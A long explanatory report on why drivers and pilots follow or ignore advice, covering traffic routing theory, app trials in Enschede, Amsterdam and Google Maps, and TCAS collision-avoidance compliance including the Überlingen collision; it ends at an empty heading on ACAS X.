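Drivers who choose selfishly miss the best split because they ignore the delay they cause each other. Each car on the direct road delays every other car on it by 3.6 seconds. When all 1,000 drivers are there, the first to switch to the ring road still takes an hour and so loses no time, while the other 999 save an hour in total. Once traffic is evenly split, the next driver to switch would lose 30 minutes and save the others 30 minutes in total, so further switching would not reduce total travel time.

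| Share on the ring road | Time on the direct road | Extra time for taking the ring road | Average time | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 60.0 minutes | 0% |
| 10% | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 54.6 minutes | 36% |
| 15.5% | 50.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 52.1 minutes | 52% |
| 31% | 41.4 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 47.2 minutes | 86% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 45.0 minutes | 100% |
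| 80% | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 50.4 minutes | 64% |

The example exaggerates the possible saving. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, drivers who choose routes selfishly can add at most a third to the lowest possible total travel time, and the two roads in the example reach that limit. Theoretical studies cited in *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) estimate the saving on larger networks at 10–30% of travel time.

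### When only some drivers obey

If an app asks half the drivers to take the ring road and 31% of them do, only 15.5% of all drivers leave the direct road. Commuters in Enschede complied at that 31% rate, but for a much smaller sacrifice. The average time is then 0.869 hours, and the app achieves about 52% of the possible saving, because the first drivers to leave a crowded road help the most.

If the share of drivers who will refuse is known, the app can compensate by advising more drivers to take the ring road. If each driver obeys with probability one half, the app can advise everyone to take it, and about half will, which brings the average trip back to 0.75 hours. The number who obey varies a little from day to day, but with 1,000 drivers this adds only about a second to the average trip. An adherence rate of 50% therefore gives the shortest possible average trip in this case. If everyone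 obeyed the same advice, all 1,000 drivers would take the ring road and the entire saving would be lost. At an adherence rate of 31%, advising everyone to take the ring road still falls short of the optimum, but it raises the saving from 52% to 86% of what is possible.

These results depend on several assumptions. Drivers who refuse the ring road, or are not asked to take it, all use the direct road. The same number of people travel every day, and they value their time equally. The app has the correct obedience rate, and drivers decide independently. A driver's willingness to take the ring road does not depend on how much longer it takes.

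The last assumption is the least realistic. The ring road takes an extra 9 minutes when few drivers obey but an extra 30 at the optimum, and someone who accepts a 9-minute detour may well refuse a 30-minute one. Advising everyone to take the ring road is also a problem, because a driver who learns that all the others have received the same message can work out that the direct road will be fairly empty.

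### Drivers who tolerate a small loss

The standard theory assumes that drivers would switch roads to save a single second. Han, Szeto and Friesz (2015), in *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium*, develop a version for drivers who don't always pick the quickest option, because of inertia or a lack of information. They credit Mahmassani and Chang with bringing the idea into traffic research in 1987. In a boundedly rational user equilibrium, nobody switches to save less than a certain amount of time, a form of satisficing. The range of travel times that drivers accept without switching is called the indifference band.

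With a threshold of 6 minutes, any division with up to 10% of drivers on the ring road is an equilibrium, since those drivers would gain at most 6 minutes by going back. An app could therefore guide 10% of drivers to the ring road and achieve 36% of the possible saving without giving any of them enough reason to leave. With a threshold of 3 minutes, it could move 5% of drivers and achieve 19% of the saving.

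Inertia can also keep traffic in a worse state than perfectly selfish drivers would reach. Suppose a widening scheme cuts the ring road's time to 45 minutes. Perfectly selfish drivers would leave the direct road until it also took 45 minutes. Drivers with a 6-minute threshold stop leaving when it takes 51, because a smaller gain isn't worth the trouble of changing. That leaves 85% of them on the direct road, and the average trip takes 50 minutes. Any share on the direct road between 65% and 85% is an equilibrium, and at 65% the average is only 41 minutes. Advice could move traffic from 85% to 65% without putting anyone on a route more than 6 minutes slower than the other, and the first drivers to change would save time.

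Han and colleagues show that any such equilibrium generally has infinitely many others close to it. They also let the threshold vary with traffic and route, since people may accept a slower road if they know it well or if it has a better surface or a nicer view. Planners therefore need to find out how large a loss drivers will tolerate.

### Commuters in Enschede

A field experiment in Enschede, in the Netherlands, tested this on real commutes. For five weeks in early 2017, an app sent 28 car commuters a route recommendation 15 minutes before they usually left. On two days a week it recommended a detour that would help relieve congestion but add about 2–7 minutes to the trip. On the other working days it recommended the usual route, so that nobody would feel they were always making the sacrifice.

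Drivers took the detour on 31% of trips when the app recommended it and they read the message in time. When the app recommended their usual route, they took it on 88% of trips and went another way on 12%. With those trips as a rough baseline, recommending the detour raised its use by at least 19 percentage points, and by more if some of the 12% took a different route. But the 31% represents only about 36 trips by a small group of volunteers, some of whom complied far more readily than others, so the rate among all drivers could be quite different.

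People accept such detours more often in a questionnaire than on the road. The researchers also asked 211 people to imagine a 28-minute commute and a message from the road authority proposing a slightly slower route, in most cases with the extra time given as 3 or 7 minutes. In the choices most comparable with the field experiment, 57% accepted the detour. The commuters in the field experiment gave more realistic answers. At least a month beforehand, 22 of them answered a question about their own journey, and 41% said they would take the detour. Those who said yes later took it 56% of the time, and the others took it 17% of the time.

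In the questionnaire, people were more likely to accept a detour when it was short and when the message gave reasons or said that others were doing the same. More of them would accept a detour to relieve congestion than to improve safety or cut emissions. In the field, neither the length of the detour nor an explanation of its purpose made a detectable difference, but the sample of 28 people was too small to rule out an effect.

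After each trip, the app asked drivers the main reason for their choice. Of the 13 who gave a reason for refusing a detour, only three said it would take too long, and none said they did not want to help. Some saw no heavy traffic on their usual road, some expected the detour to be congested, and some doubted that one driver could make a difference. That doubt was correct in this experiment, because 28 drivers are too few to noticeably relieve a city's roads.

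The drivers who saw a clear road may also have been right. If only 400 people are driving in the two-road example, perhaps because it is a holiday, the direct road takes 24 minutes with all of them on it. Sending one driver round by the ring road would add 36 minutes to that driver's trip and save the others 24 minutes in total. Refusing the detour is therefore better for the network as well as the driver, and a driver who can see the road may realise this before the app's advice reflects it.

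Even if every driver followed the advice, it might not save much time on real roads. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* (2019) simulated a social routing service on a large existing network and found that full compliance would cut total travel time by 3.6%, or about a minute on a 28-minute commute. About 30% of travellers would have to be willing to take a detour to achieve half of this saving. A minority of willing drivers also produced about half the benefit in the example of the two roads, but the total saving there was far larger.

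### What Amsterdam's app asked of drivers

The Amsterdam Practical Trial of 2015 was much larger. Almost 20,000 people used a free app called Superroute at least once, and a companion app guided visitors to concerts and other events. Superroute proposed up to three routes before a trip and looked for a better one every 3 minutes during it. It accounted for the spare capacity on each road and the routes it had already given to other users, so it did not send everyone down the quickest route.

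The advice could add at most 3 minutes to a trip. The app also sorted users into four types by what they cared about, such as total time, congestion or time on motorways, and tried to give the slower routes to people who might prefer them for another reason. So many trips probably involved no sacrifice. Someone who dislikes queuing, for example, may prefer a steady 31-minute route to a congested 29-minute one.

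Wilmink and colleagues found that drivers followed the advice given during the trip on about half of 15,577 trips, using a fairly lenient definition. The researchers marked the points on the road network where a driver has a real choice of route. They counted drivers as following the advice "substantially" if they left the recommended route without changing the main choices, for example by cutting through a side street. Drivers followed the advice completely on about a fifth of the trips.

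The researchers could also assess only a small and probably unusual selection of trips. On 88% of all trips, people looked at the advice before leaving but did not use the app to navigate. The researchers could establish what the driver had done on only about 60% of the remaining trips, because on the others people entered a vague destination or ended the navigation early. That leaves about 7% of all trips, made by people who had chosen a route from the app's list and switched on its directions. Half of them still went a different way at some point.

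| | What the advice asked | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Enschede, usual route | Nothing | 88% |
| Enschede, imagined detour | 3 or 7 extra minutes, or an unstated amount | 57% |
| Amsterdam, during the trip | At most 3 extra minutes, often none | 50% |
| Enschede, actual detour | About 2–7 extra minutes | 31% |

The Amsterdam rate is therefore not evidence that half of all drivers will make a sacrifice for others. It also does not show how many drivers changed their route, since it includes those who would have taken the recommended route anyway. In a survey of frequent users, 41% said the app usually led them to take a different route from the one they had planned. Some drivers also deviated for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, such as having to pick somebody up on the way, which the app had no information about.

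Professional drivers also deviate. Wilmink and colleagues describe an earlier test by Arentze and colleagues in which 100 truck drivers used a navigation system that preferred roads suitable for trucks and took account of the nuisance of driving through built-up areas. The drivers left the recommended route an average of 2.55 times a day, mainly because of travel time or because the road was hard for them to use. The system still shifted some of their driving from small roads to larger ones.

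The Amsterdam researchers could not detect any effect on traffic. On most roads only a few users drove at the same time, and congestion was growing anyway as the Dutch economy recovered. In a separate computer model, total delay fell by 2.4–3.4% when 10% of drivers used the app and always followed its advice, and by 21–31% when 90% did.

These figures are hard to compare with the 3.6% from the other simulation because they refer to delay, which is only part of travel time. If delays make up a fifth of driving time, cutting them by 21% reduces travel time by about 4%. In addition, drivers without the app in this model chose routes using average travel times from the past two months, while drivers with it knew about that day's jams. Much of the benefit could therefore come from better information, which drivers want for themselves, and little from their willingness to help others.

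### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google already advises so many drivers that its advice can change the traffic on a road. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Cities*, in which Google Maps steered drivers away from congested roads in ten large American cities. For each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and raised the penalty that the routing software assigned to driving on them. The software then preferred another route if it had a similar travel time and used similar types of road.

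The experiment ran for six months, switching between the altered and the normal software from one day to the next so that it could compare whole cities on different days. The main benefit comes when some drivers leave a crowded road and the remaining drivers speed up, including those whose routes Google did not alter. Altering randomly chosen trips would have been simpler, but altered and unaltered trips would have shared the faster road, so comparing them would have shown little or no gain.

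Fewer than 2% of trips received an altered recommendation. Averaged over the cities, speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments. Speeds on all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% during the morning and afternoon peaks. The effect was larger where the researchers targeted highways, as in Los Angeles, which saw speeds rise by about 4.6%, according to the SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

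Individual drivers would hardly have noticed the gain, since a 2% higher speed saves about 6 seconds on a stretch of road that normally takes 5 minutes. But everyone on the road benefited, whether or not they used Google Maps. The gain also required rerouting few cars, although the share leaving the targeted segments may have been well above 2%, since most trips in a city don't use those segments.

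Arora and Kreidieh give the share of trips that received an altered recommendation, but they don't report how many of those drivers followed it. Some clearly did, because the study's map of Atlanta shows traffic moving from the central highway to roads around the edge of the city. Roepel (2026) notes in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that users could still choose any route, and that the study lists people ignoring the recommended route as a factor still to be considered.

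Not knowing how many drivers took the altered routes matters little when deciding whether to introduce them. The experiment measured the effect of giving the advice, however many drivers followed it, and a city that gave the same advice would get the same kind of result. The number matters more to anyone who wants a larger effect. If nearly everyone took the altered route, Google could move more cars only by altering more trips, and those trips would have worse alternatives. If only a third took it, Google could move up to three times as many cars by making the same advice more convincing.

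Google did not need much goodwill from drivers, because the alternative routes had similar travel times. Drivers generally choose the quickest road, which fills until it is about as slow as the next best one. Some drivers on a congested road therefore have another route that would take almost no longer, and moving these drivers also helps the network most, as with the first driver to leave the direct road. A difference of a few seconds is well within anyone's indifference band. The app in Enschede had to persuade people to give up several minutes for others, whereas drivers in Google's experiment saw an ordinary route recommendation.

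This approach can achieve only part of the possible saving. In the two-road example, the first 5% of drivers lose at most 3 minutes each and produce 19% of that saving, but the rest requires drivers to give up more time. Google's results therefore show that diversions work when they add very little time, but provide little evidence of how drivers would respond to longer ones.

Clearer roads could also attract more traffic. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful", because people will start driving more if they notice the improvement. This was one reason for keeping the changes small. Switching the software from day to day could not have revealed such a slow response, just as alternating shifts at Amazon would not show the effects of permanent enforcement.

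### Predicting who will follow the advice

The calculation for the two roads used the same compliance rate for every driver. In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) propose a method that learns how likely each driver is to follow each route before it gives any advice.

The method first calculates the system optimum, which gives a target for the number of cars on each road. It then trains a random forest on past recommendations and drivers' responses to them. For a new trip, this model uses facts such as the origin, the destination and the length of the route to estimate the probability that the driver will accept it. Finally, the method chooses one recommendation for each driver so that the expected number of cars on every road comes as close as possible to the target:

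minimise: sum over all roads of |target number of cars − expected number of cars|

The routing software counts a driver with a 60% chance of accepting a route as 0.6 of a car on that route, and spreads the other 0.4 equally over the driver's remaining options. Alibaba's software also predicted refusals, but it used the predictions to give packers the larger box they were likely to take anyway. The routing software uses its predictions to decide which drivers to ask to take a route they would not otherwise take.

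Bang and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers in a grid of 16 junctions. The drivers chose routes by a logit rule based on risk, travel time, tolls and a dislike of departing from the recommendation. After 200 simulated days, the model predicted correctly in 86% of cases whether a driver would accept a route.

| How the software treats refusals | Total travel time (perfect obedience = 100) |
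|---|---|
| All drivers obey | 100.0 |
| It knows every driver's true probability of obeying | 102.4 |
| It learns the probabilities from past choices | 102.5 |
| It wrongly assumes that everyone obeys | 102.7 |
| No advice, and drivers choose selfishly | 176.9 |

Learning the probabilities worked almost as well as knowing them, but it reduced travel time by only 0.2% compared with assuming that everyone obeys. In the two-road example, allowing for an obedience rate of 31% raised the saving from 52% to 86% of what was possible. The results probably differ because refusals in the two-road example all push traffic the same way. In a grid, one driver may ignore advice to take a street while another ignores advice to avoid it, so many refusals cancel out.

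Bang and colleagues expect a larger advantage in more complex networks and among more varied drivers. This is plausible, particularly where most drivers who refuse the advice return to the same popular highway. The method does not yet account for that pattern, because it assumes that a driver who refuses is equally likely to take any other route. The result for selfish drivers also calls for some caution, because it is 77% worse than the optimum, far more than the 10–30% in the theoretical studies that Wilmink and colleagues cite. Advice would probably achieve less among real commuters, who have already learned to avoid the worst jams.

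Using the method on real roads would require a record of how drivers responded to earlier detours, which a service that has only recommended quick routes does not have. The drivers in Enschede followed advice to take their usual route 88% of the time, and a model trained only on those responses would have badly overestimated how many would take the detour.

### When too many drivers follow

Advice can make traffic worse if too many people follow it. Suppose that the drivers in the two-road example have split evenly because half of them don't know how quick the direct road is. The average trip takes 45 minutes. An app then shows everyone that the direct road takes only 30 minutes, so the other half switch to it, and it now takes an hour. The drivers who switched gain nothing, and those who were already there lose 30 minutes. The recommendation was accurate when the app made it. Taxi drivers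 who all head for the same busy district have a similar problem.

An app that aims for the system optimum can make the opposite mistake and underestimate how many drivers will follow its advice. If it advises everyone to take the ring road because it expects half to refuse, but 80% obey, the average trip takes 50.4 minutes instead of the 45 it would take if half obeyed. Advising only half the drivers, with the same 80% obeying, would have given an average of 45.6 minutes. Adherence in the Amsterdam trial was higher at the end than at the start, so an estimate of adherence can go out of date even when the service is improving.

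*Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) studied the first problem by simulating traffic in three cities and varying the share of vehicles that followed routes from commercial navigation services. When most vehicles followed them, drivers used fewer different roads in every city and with every service, and congestion and emissions became concentrated on those roads. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* adds that a service can reduce total emissions while few people use it, but this benefit shrinks or disappears above a threshold of use that depends on the city and the service.

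These simulations concern ordinary advice, which gives each driver a quick route without counting the others who will receive the same one, so they are not evidence against advice that spreads drivers out. The Amsterdam app was designed to avoid sending too many drivers the same way by keeping track of the routes it had already given out. However, a service can count only its own users, so two services that send drivers down the same quiet road could still congest it.

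### Who takes the long way round

At the system optimum for the two roads, half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half, on the ring road, take an hour. Everyone took an hour when drivers chose selfishly, so nobody is worse off, but the drivers on the ring road get none of the time savings they make possible. If drivers took turns, each using the ring road every other day, they would all average 45 minutes. The Enschede app followed the same principle when it limited detours to two days a week.

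Taking turns works only if most drivers comply. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* found that the fewer travellers comply, the longer the detours for those who do. Suppose a planner wants to remove ten cars from a jam of 40, and the available detours would add 1 minute for ten of the drivers, 2 minutes for another ten, 3 for another ten and 4 for the rest. If everyone is willing, the planner asks the first ten, who lose 1 minute each. If only three in each group are willing, the planner needs all of those with detours of 1, 2 and 3 minutes and one with a detour of 4. These ten drivers lose an average of 2.2 minutes, while those who refused a 1-minute detour lose no time.

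In the simulation, the time saved and the fairness of the result also depended strongly on how the willing drivers were spread across origins and destinations. If most of them come from one suburb, its residents make most of the detours, and they can do little to relieve a jam on the other side of the city.

Software that learns which drivers follow its advice could make this worse. The method of Bang and colleagues is designed only to match the target flows, and its formula doesn't limit how often the same person takes a detour. A driver with a 90% chance of accepting is more useful for meeting those targets than one with a 20% chance, so cooperative drivers may receive more than their share of the slow routes. They could avoid this by refusing a few times, much as packers might get roomier boxes by rejecting tight ones. Limiting the extra minutes each driver receives in a month would reduce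 the incentive to refuse, but it would also add some congestion.

A toll on the direct road would deal with the drivers who refuse the advice. At the optimum, each car on that road delays the others by a total of 30 minutes, which is worth €7.50 if an hour is worth €15. A €7.50 toll would offset the time a driver saves by taking the direct road, so an even split would be stable without relying on goodwill. The toll alone leaves drivers no better off, because those on the direct road pay for the time they save. But it raises €3,750 every morning, and if the city returns this equally to all 1,000 drivers, each receives €3.75, the value of the 15 minutes that the average driver saves. In practice, people value their time differently, and richer drivers can pay a toll more easily.

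Diverted cars bring noise and fumes to people who live beside the alternative roads, who have no say in whether drivers follow the advice. Google reduced this risk by choosing alternatives of a similar road type, so that highway drivers would not normally be sent onto residential streets. The average speed across all affected roads rose, but some streets may still have become slower or busier.

Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed city authorities or the drivers it rerouted, according to Slashdot. The routes had similar travel times, so few of those drivers can have lost much. Secrecy would be harder to defend for detours of several minutes. It could also backfire, because drivers who discover that their app has been sending them on slower routes may start to doubt all its advice, including the routes that would save them time.

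## Pilots and collision-avoidance instructions

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which can coordinate the escape instructions it gives to the crews of two aircraft. A pilot who departs from an instruction can therefore undo the other pilot's correct response. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller.

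### How TCAS separates two aircraft

TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart, and it needs no equipment on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains how it works. The system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay of each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, the computer projects the flight paths and estimates the time until the aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, a voice announces "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. If the projected vertical gap is still too small at 35 seconds, TCAS issues an instruction called a resolution advisory.

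When both aircraft need to move, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". TCAS instructions never include a turn. The system is designed on the assumption that each crew will react within five seconds and accelerate gently to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

If two aircraft are at the same height and 35 seconds from meeting, a crew that responds as TCAS assumes will climb or descend about 710 feet in that time.

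| Crew told to climb | Crew told to descend | Vertical gap when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,420 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 710 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet |
| Descends | Climbs | 1,420 feet |

If one crew ignores its instruction, the vertical gap between the aircraft is half what it would have been, and if that crew does the opposite, there is no gap. But if both crews do the opposite, they pass as safely as if both had obeyed, because safety depends on the crews choosing different directions, not on which crew chooses which.

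### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet in airspace controlled from Zurich.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a backup mode that lacked the usual visual conflict warning, and the direct telephone lines were off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

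| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, and both aircraft start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
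| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, had pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second order to descend ended the discussion.

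The controller's order came too late to maintain the required distance between the aircraft, but it could still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The Boeing's descent would also have taken it clear of the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. Because both aircraft descended, they stayed at the same height and collided.

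BFU could not establish why the instructor chose the controller's order. The instructor may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, doubted that TCAS could overrule them, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite instruction. The last possibility is the most troubling. The instructor knew about the controller's order, which TCAS did not have, but may not have realised that TCAS had already told the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know about the Boeing's instruction, because no automatic message about the TCAS instructions reached the ground.

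TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Over Überlingen, the two aircraft stayed at almost the same height as they descended, so they never met the condition and TCAS kept issuing climb instructions to the Tupolev.

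### Unclear rules and the changes that followed

The rules gave the Tupolev's crew reasons to follow either TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but put the warning in a largely technical document. ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's clearance.

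The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS but described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. It also listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". The crew had practised on the ground in a real aircraft but never in a simulator, and neither pilot at the controls had experienced a real TCAS instruction.

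In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. In 2003, it asked the Swiss regulator to ensure that Zurich kept at least two controllers on duty at all times. In 2004, it called for uniform rules, simulator training, a rewritten manufacturer's manual and automatic messages to controllers. Under the current ICAO rule, as OPSGROUP summarises it, crews must follow a TCAS instruction unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, prevents it. If this means departing from a clearance, they must also tell the controller immediately, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

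### How often pilots comply

Clearer rules have not brought pilots close to full compliance with collision-avoidance instructions. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied compliance for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic safety, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They used a year of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, and examined 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least 8 seconds.

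*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that in the first results crews correctly followed only 38% of instructions and did not follow, or flew opposite to, 58%. The opposite responses alone made up 34%, according to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots. For "climb" and "descend", compliance never exceeded 30%. FlightGlobal reported that about half of the crews changed height too slowly and up to 22% went the wrong way.

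Some of these failures were probably just late responses. A pilot who gives the response TCAS is designed for, reacting after five seconds and then accelerating at the assumed rate, takes 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute, and so falls slightly short at the 8-second check. A pilot climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when told to descend would still be climbing after 9 seconds, and could appear to be disobeying. The radar data also came only every 4 seconds and did not include the exact times of the instructions.

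Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and they still found that pilots often responded incorrectly. Results were markedly better when they checked responses after 12 seconds, but crews were still flying almost a third of instructions incorrectly. Where crews had responded correctly, the aircraft passed farther apart vertically.

Other ways of measuring compliance give quite different figures:

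| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| European radar data, 8 seconds after the instruction | 38% followed correctly, 34% flown in the opposite direction |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries | 15% not followed, 6% opposite responses |
| Simulator experiment | Full compliance in 68% of runs |

*TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises the survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA. Pilots may remember a slow or weak response as compliance, and those who had ignored an instruction may have been less willing to answer. The simulator result comes from *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013). Pilots in that study complied for 96.6% of the time that an instruction was active, which suggests that many of the incomplete responses were brief lapses.

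Unlike the radar study, the survey covered pilots' reasons. In 45% of the cases where pilots did not follow an instruction, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. Such sightings are often unreliable, although they feel like information that the collision-avoidance system lacks. BFU notes that pilots cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height and direction on a dark night. The Tupolev's instructor was looking for the Boeing on the right, where the controller had wrongly said it was, while it approached from the left.

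Pilots also get little practice. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial instructions, or about one for every 7,000 flight hours. A pilot flying 850 hours a year in that airspace would receive one about every eight years. Training has to make up for this, but *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots practise the more demanding instructions, in which one aircraft crosses the other's height, only about 30% of the time. Realistic, unannounced simulator exercises make pilots less likely to ignore an instruction.

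Some crews receive no instructions because their TCAS is set only to announce traffic. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew this way for longer than the rules allow. IATA's 2025 plans included adding the second method to the flight-data dashboard it provides to airlines, according to its *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*. Data recorded on board avoid the radar delay and could show more clearly which crews responded late and which refused to comply.

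### Clearer words and automatic manoeuvres

The TCAS instruction "adjust vertical speed" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but its wording did not specify the direction of the change. *TCAS revisited* (2006), a blog post relaying a EUROCONTROL warning, describes an Airbus A319 that received this instruction while climbing at 2,500 feet per minute. The pilot increased the climb to 7,000 feet per minute and reached the same height as a descending Fokker 100 that was 1.3 nautical miles away. The Fokker's crew had followed its own instruction correctly.

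TCAS version 7.1, which became compulsory in Europe in 2015, replaced the phrase with "level off". The new wording names the result, so a pilot does not have to work out whether "adjust" means faster or slower. It should prevent the A319 pilot's mistake, but it cannot make a pilot react sooner. In the radar data, crews appear to have followed other instructions, including "level off", more often than "climb" or "descend", but a larger share of their responses to these other instructions was classed as opposite to the instruction. An aircraft that is slowing its climb but has not yet levelled off is still going up, so some of these responses may have been late rather than mistaken. The study does not compare "level off" with the old wording.

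The aircraft can also fly the manoeuvre itself. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to do this partly because it feared that pilots would respond slowly or incorrectly, according to 50 Sky Shades. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes both the automatic manoeuvre and a function that tries to prevent alerts. Automation removes most of the reaction time, and the pilot does not have to overcome the instinct to fly away from an aircraft that looks close.

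In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic manoeuvres led to full compliance more often, but compliance fell sharply when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's height. Pilots may take back control because they see their aircraft heading towards the other one. If so, they need to practise watching the automatic manoeuvre as well as flying it by hand.

### Calculating advice for an uncertain pilot

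TCAS uses a complicated set of hand-written rules and predicts flight paths as if every pilot responded the same way. Its successor, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing since 2008, takes its logic from a Markov decision process. The engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works backwards from the possible collision to find the best instruction in every situation.

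*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) accounts for uncertainty about how the pilot will respond. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalties are 0.01 for issuing an instruction, 0.009 for strengthening it and 0.01 for reversing it. Issuing an instruction is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by more than about 1 percentage point, ignoring any later changes to the instruction.

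A pilot who has not yet responded to the first instruction does so with probability 1/6 each second. The average delay is 5 seconds, but about a third of pilots have still not responded after 5 seconds and 13% after 10. If the instruction changes, the pilot responds to the new one with probability 1/4 each second, for an average delay of 3 seconds. The paper compares two assumptions about what the pilot does during this second delay. Under one, the pilot follows no instruction, and under the other, the pilot may keep following the old one.

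This difference changes the best advice. Suppose a pilot is already descending as instructed, and the software could ask for a faster descent. If a new instruction might make the pilot stop responding altogether, leaving the old one in place is often safer. If the pilot would at least continue the old descent, the stronger instruction is less risky, and the software uses it more. But continuing the old descent is dangerous when the aircraft should climb instead. If the pilot might do so, the software orders the reversal in more situations, to leave time for a slow change of direction.

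The software infers whether a pilot is obeying by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with what each possible response would produce, and it updates the probability of each response every second. In one simulated encounter, it calculated an expected cost of 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no instruction and 0.055 for "climb". It issued "descend", and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. When TCAS handled the same encounter, it gave that instruction six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision.

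Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then tested each set of rules on half a million simulated encounters. The results below are near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Logic | Predictable pilot | Pilot who may stop responding after a change | Pilot who may continue the old manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |
| Computed for a predictable pilot | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Computed for a pilot who may stop responding | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
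| Computed for a pilot who may continue | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

When a pilot might stop responding, allowing for that behaviour cut near collisions by almost half compared with assuming a predictable pilot, and it barely worsened performance when the pilot was predictable. In the road simulation by Bang and colleagues, learning who would refuse advice reduced travel time by only 0.2% because many refusals cancelled out, whereas nothing offsets a pilot's late climb.

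In the simulation, the computed logic issued instructions in 12–13% of encounters, compared with 47.5% for TCAS, and allowed fewer near collisions. Most of TCAS's alerts in the simulation were therefore probably unnecessary. A pilot who ignores an unnecessary instruction sees nothing bad happen and may ignore the next one too.

The simulations gave only one aircraft a collision-avoidance system, so they leave out the problem of coordinating two crews that arose at Überlingen. This still resembles most encounters in the European radar study, where only one aircraft received an instruction in 84% of cases. The simulated pilots also comply too often. If the first instruction stays in force, only about 1 in 700 would fail to respond within 35 seconds, whereas real pilots admitted to not following 15% of instructions. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision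 Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, add that the standard models ignore the circumstances of each encounter and so can underestimate the risk of collision.

### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

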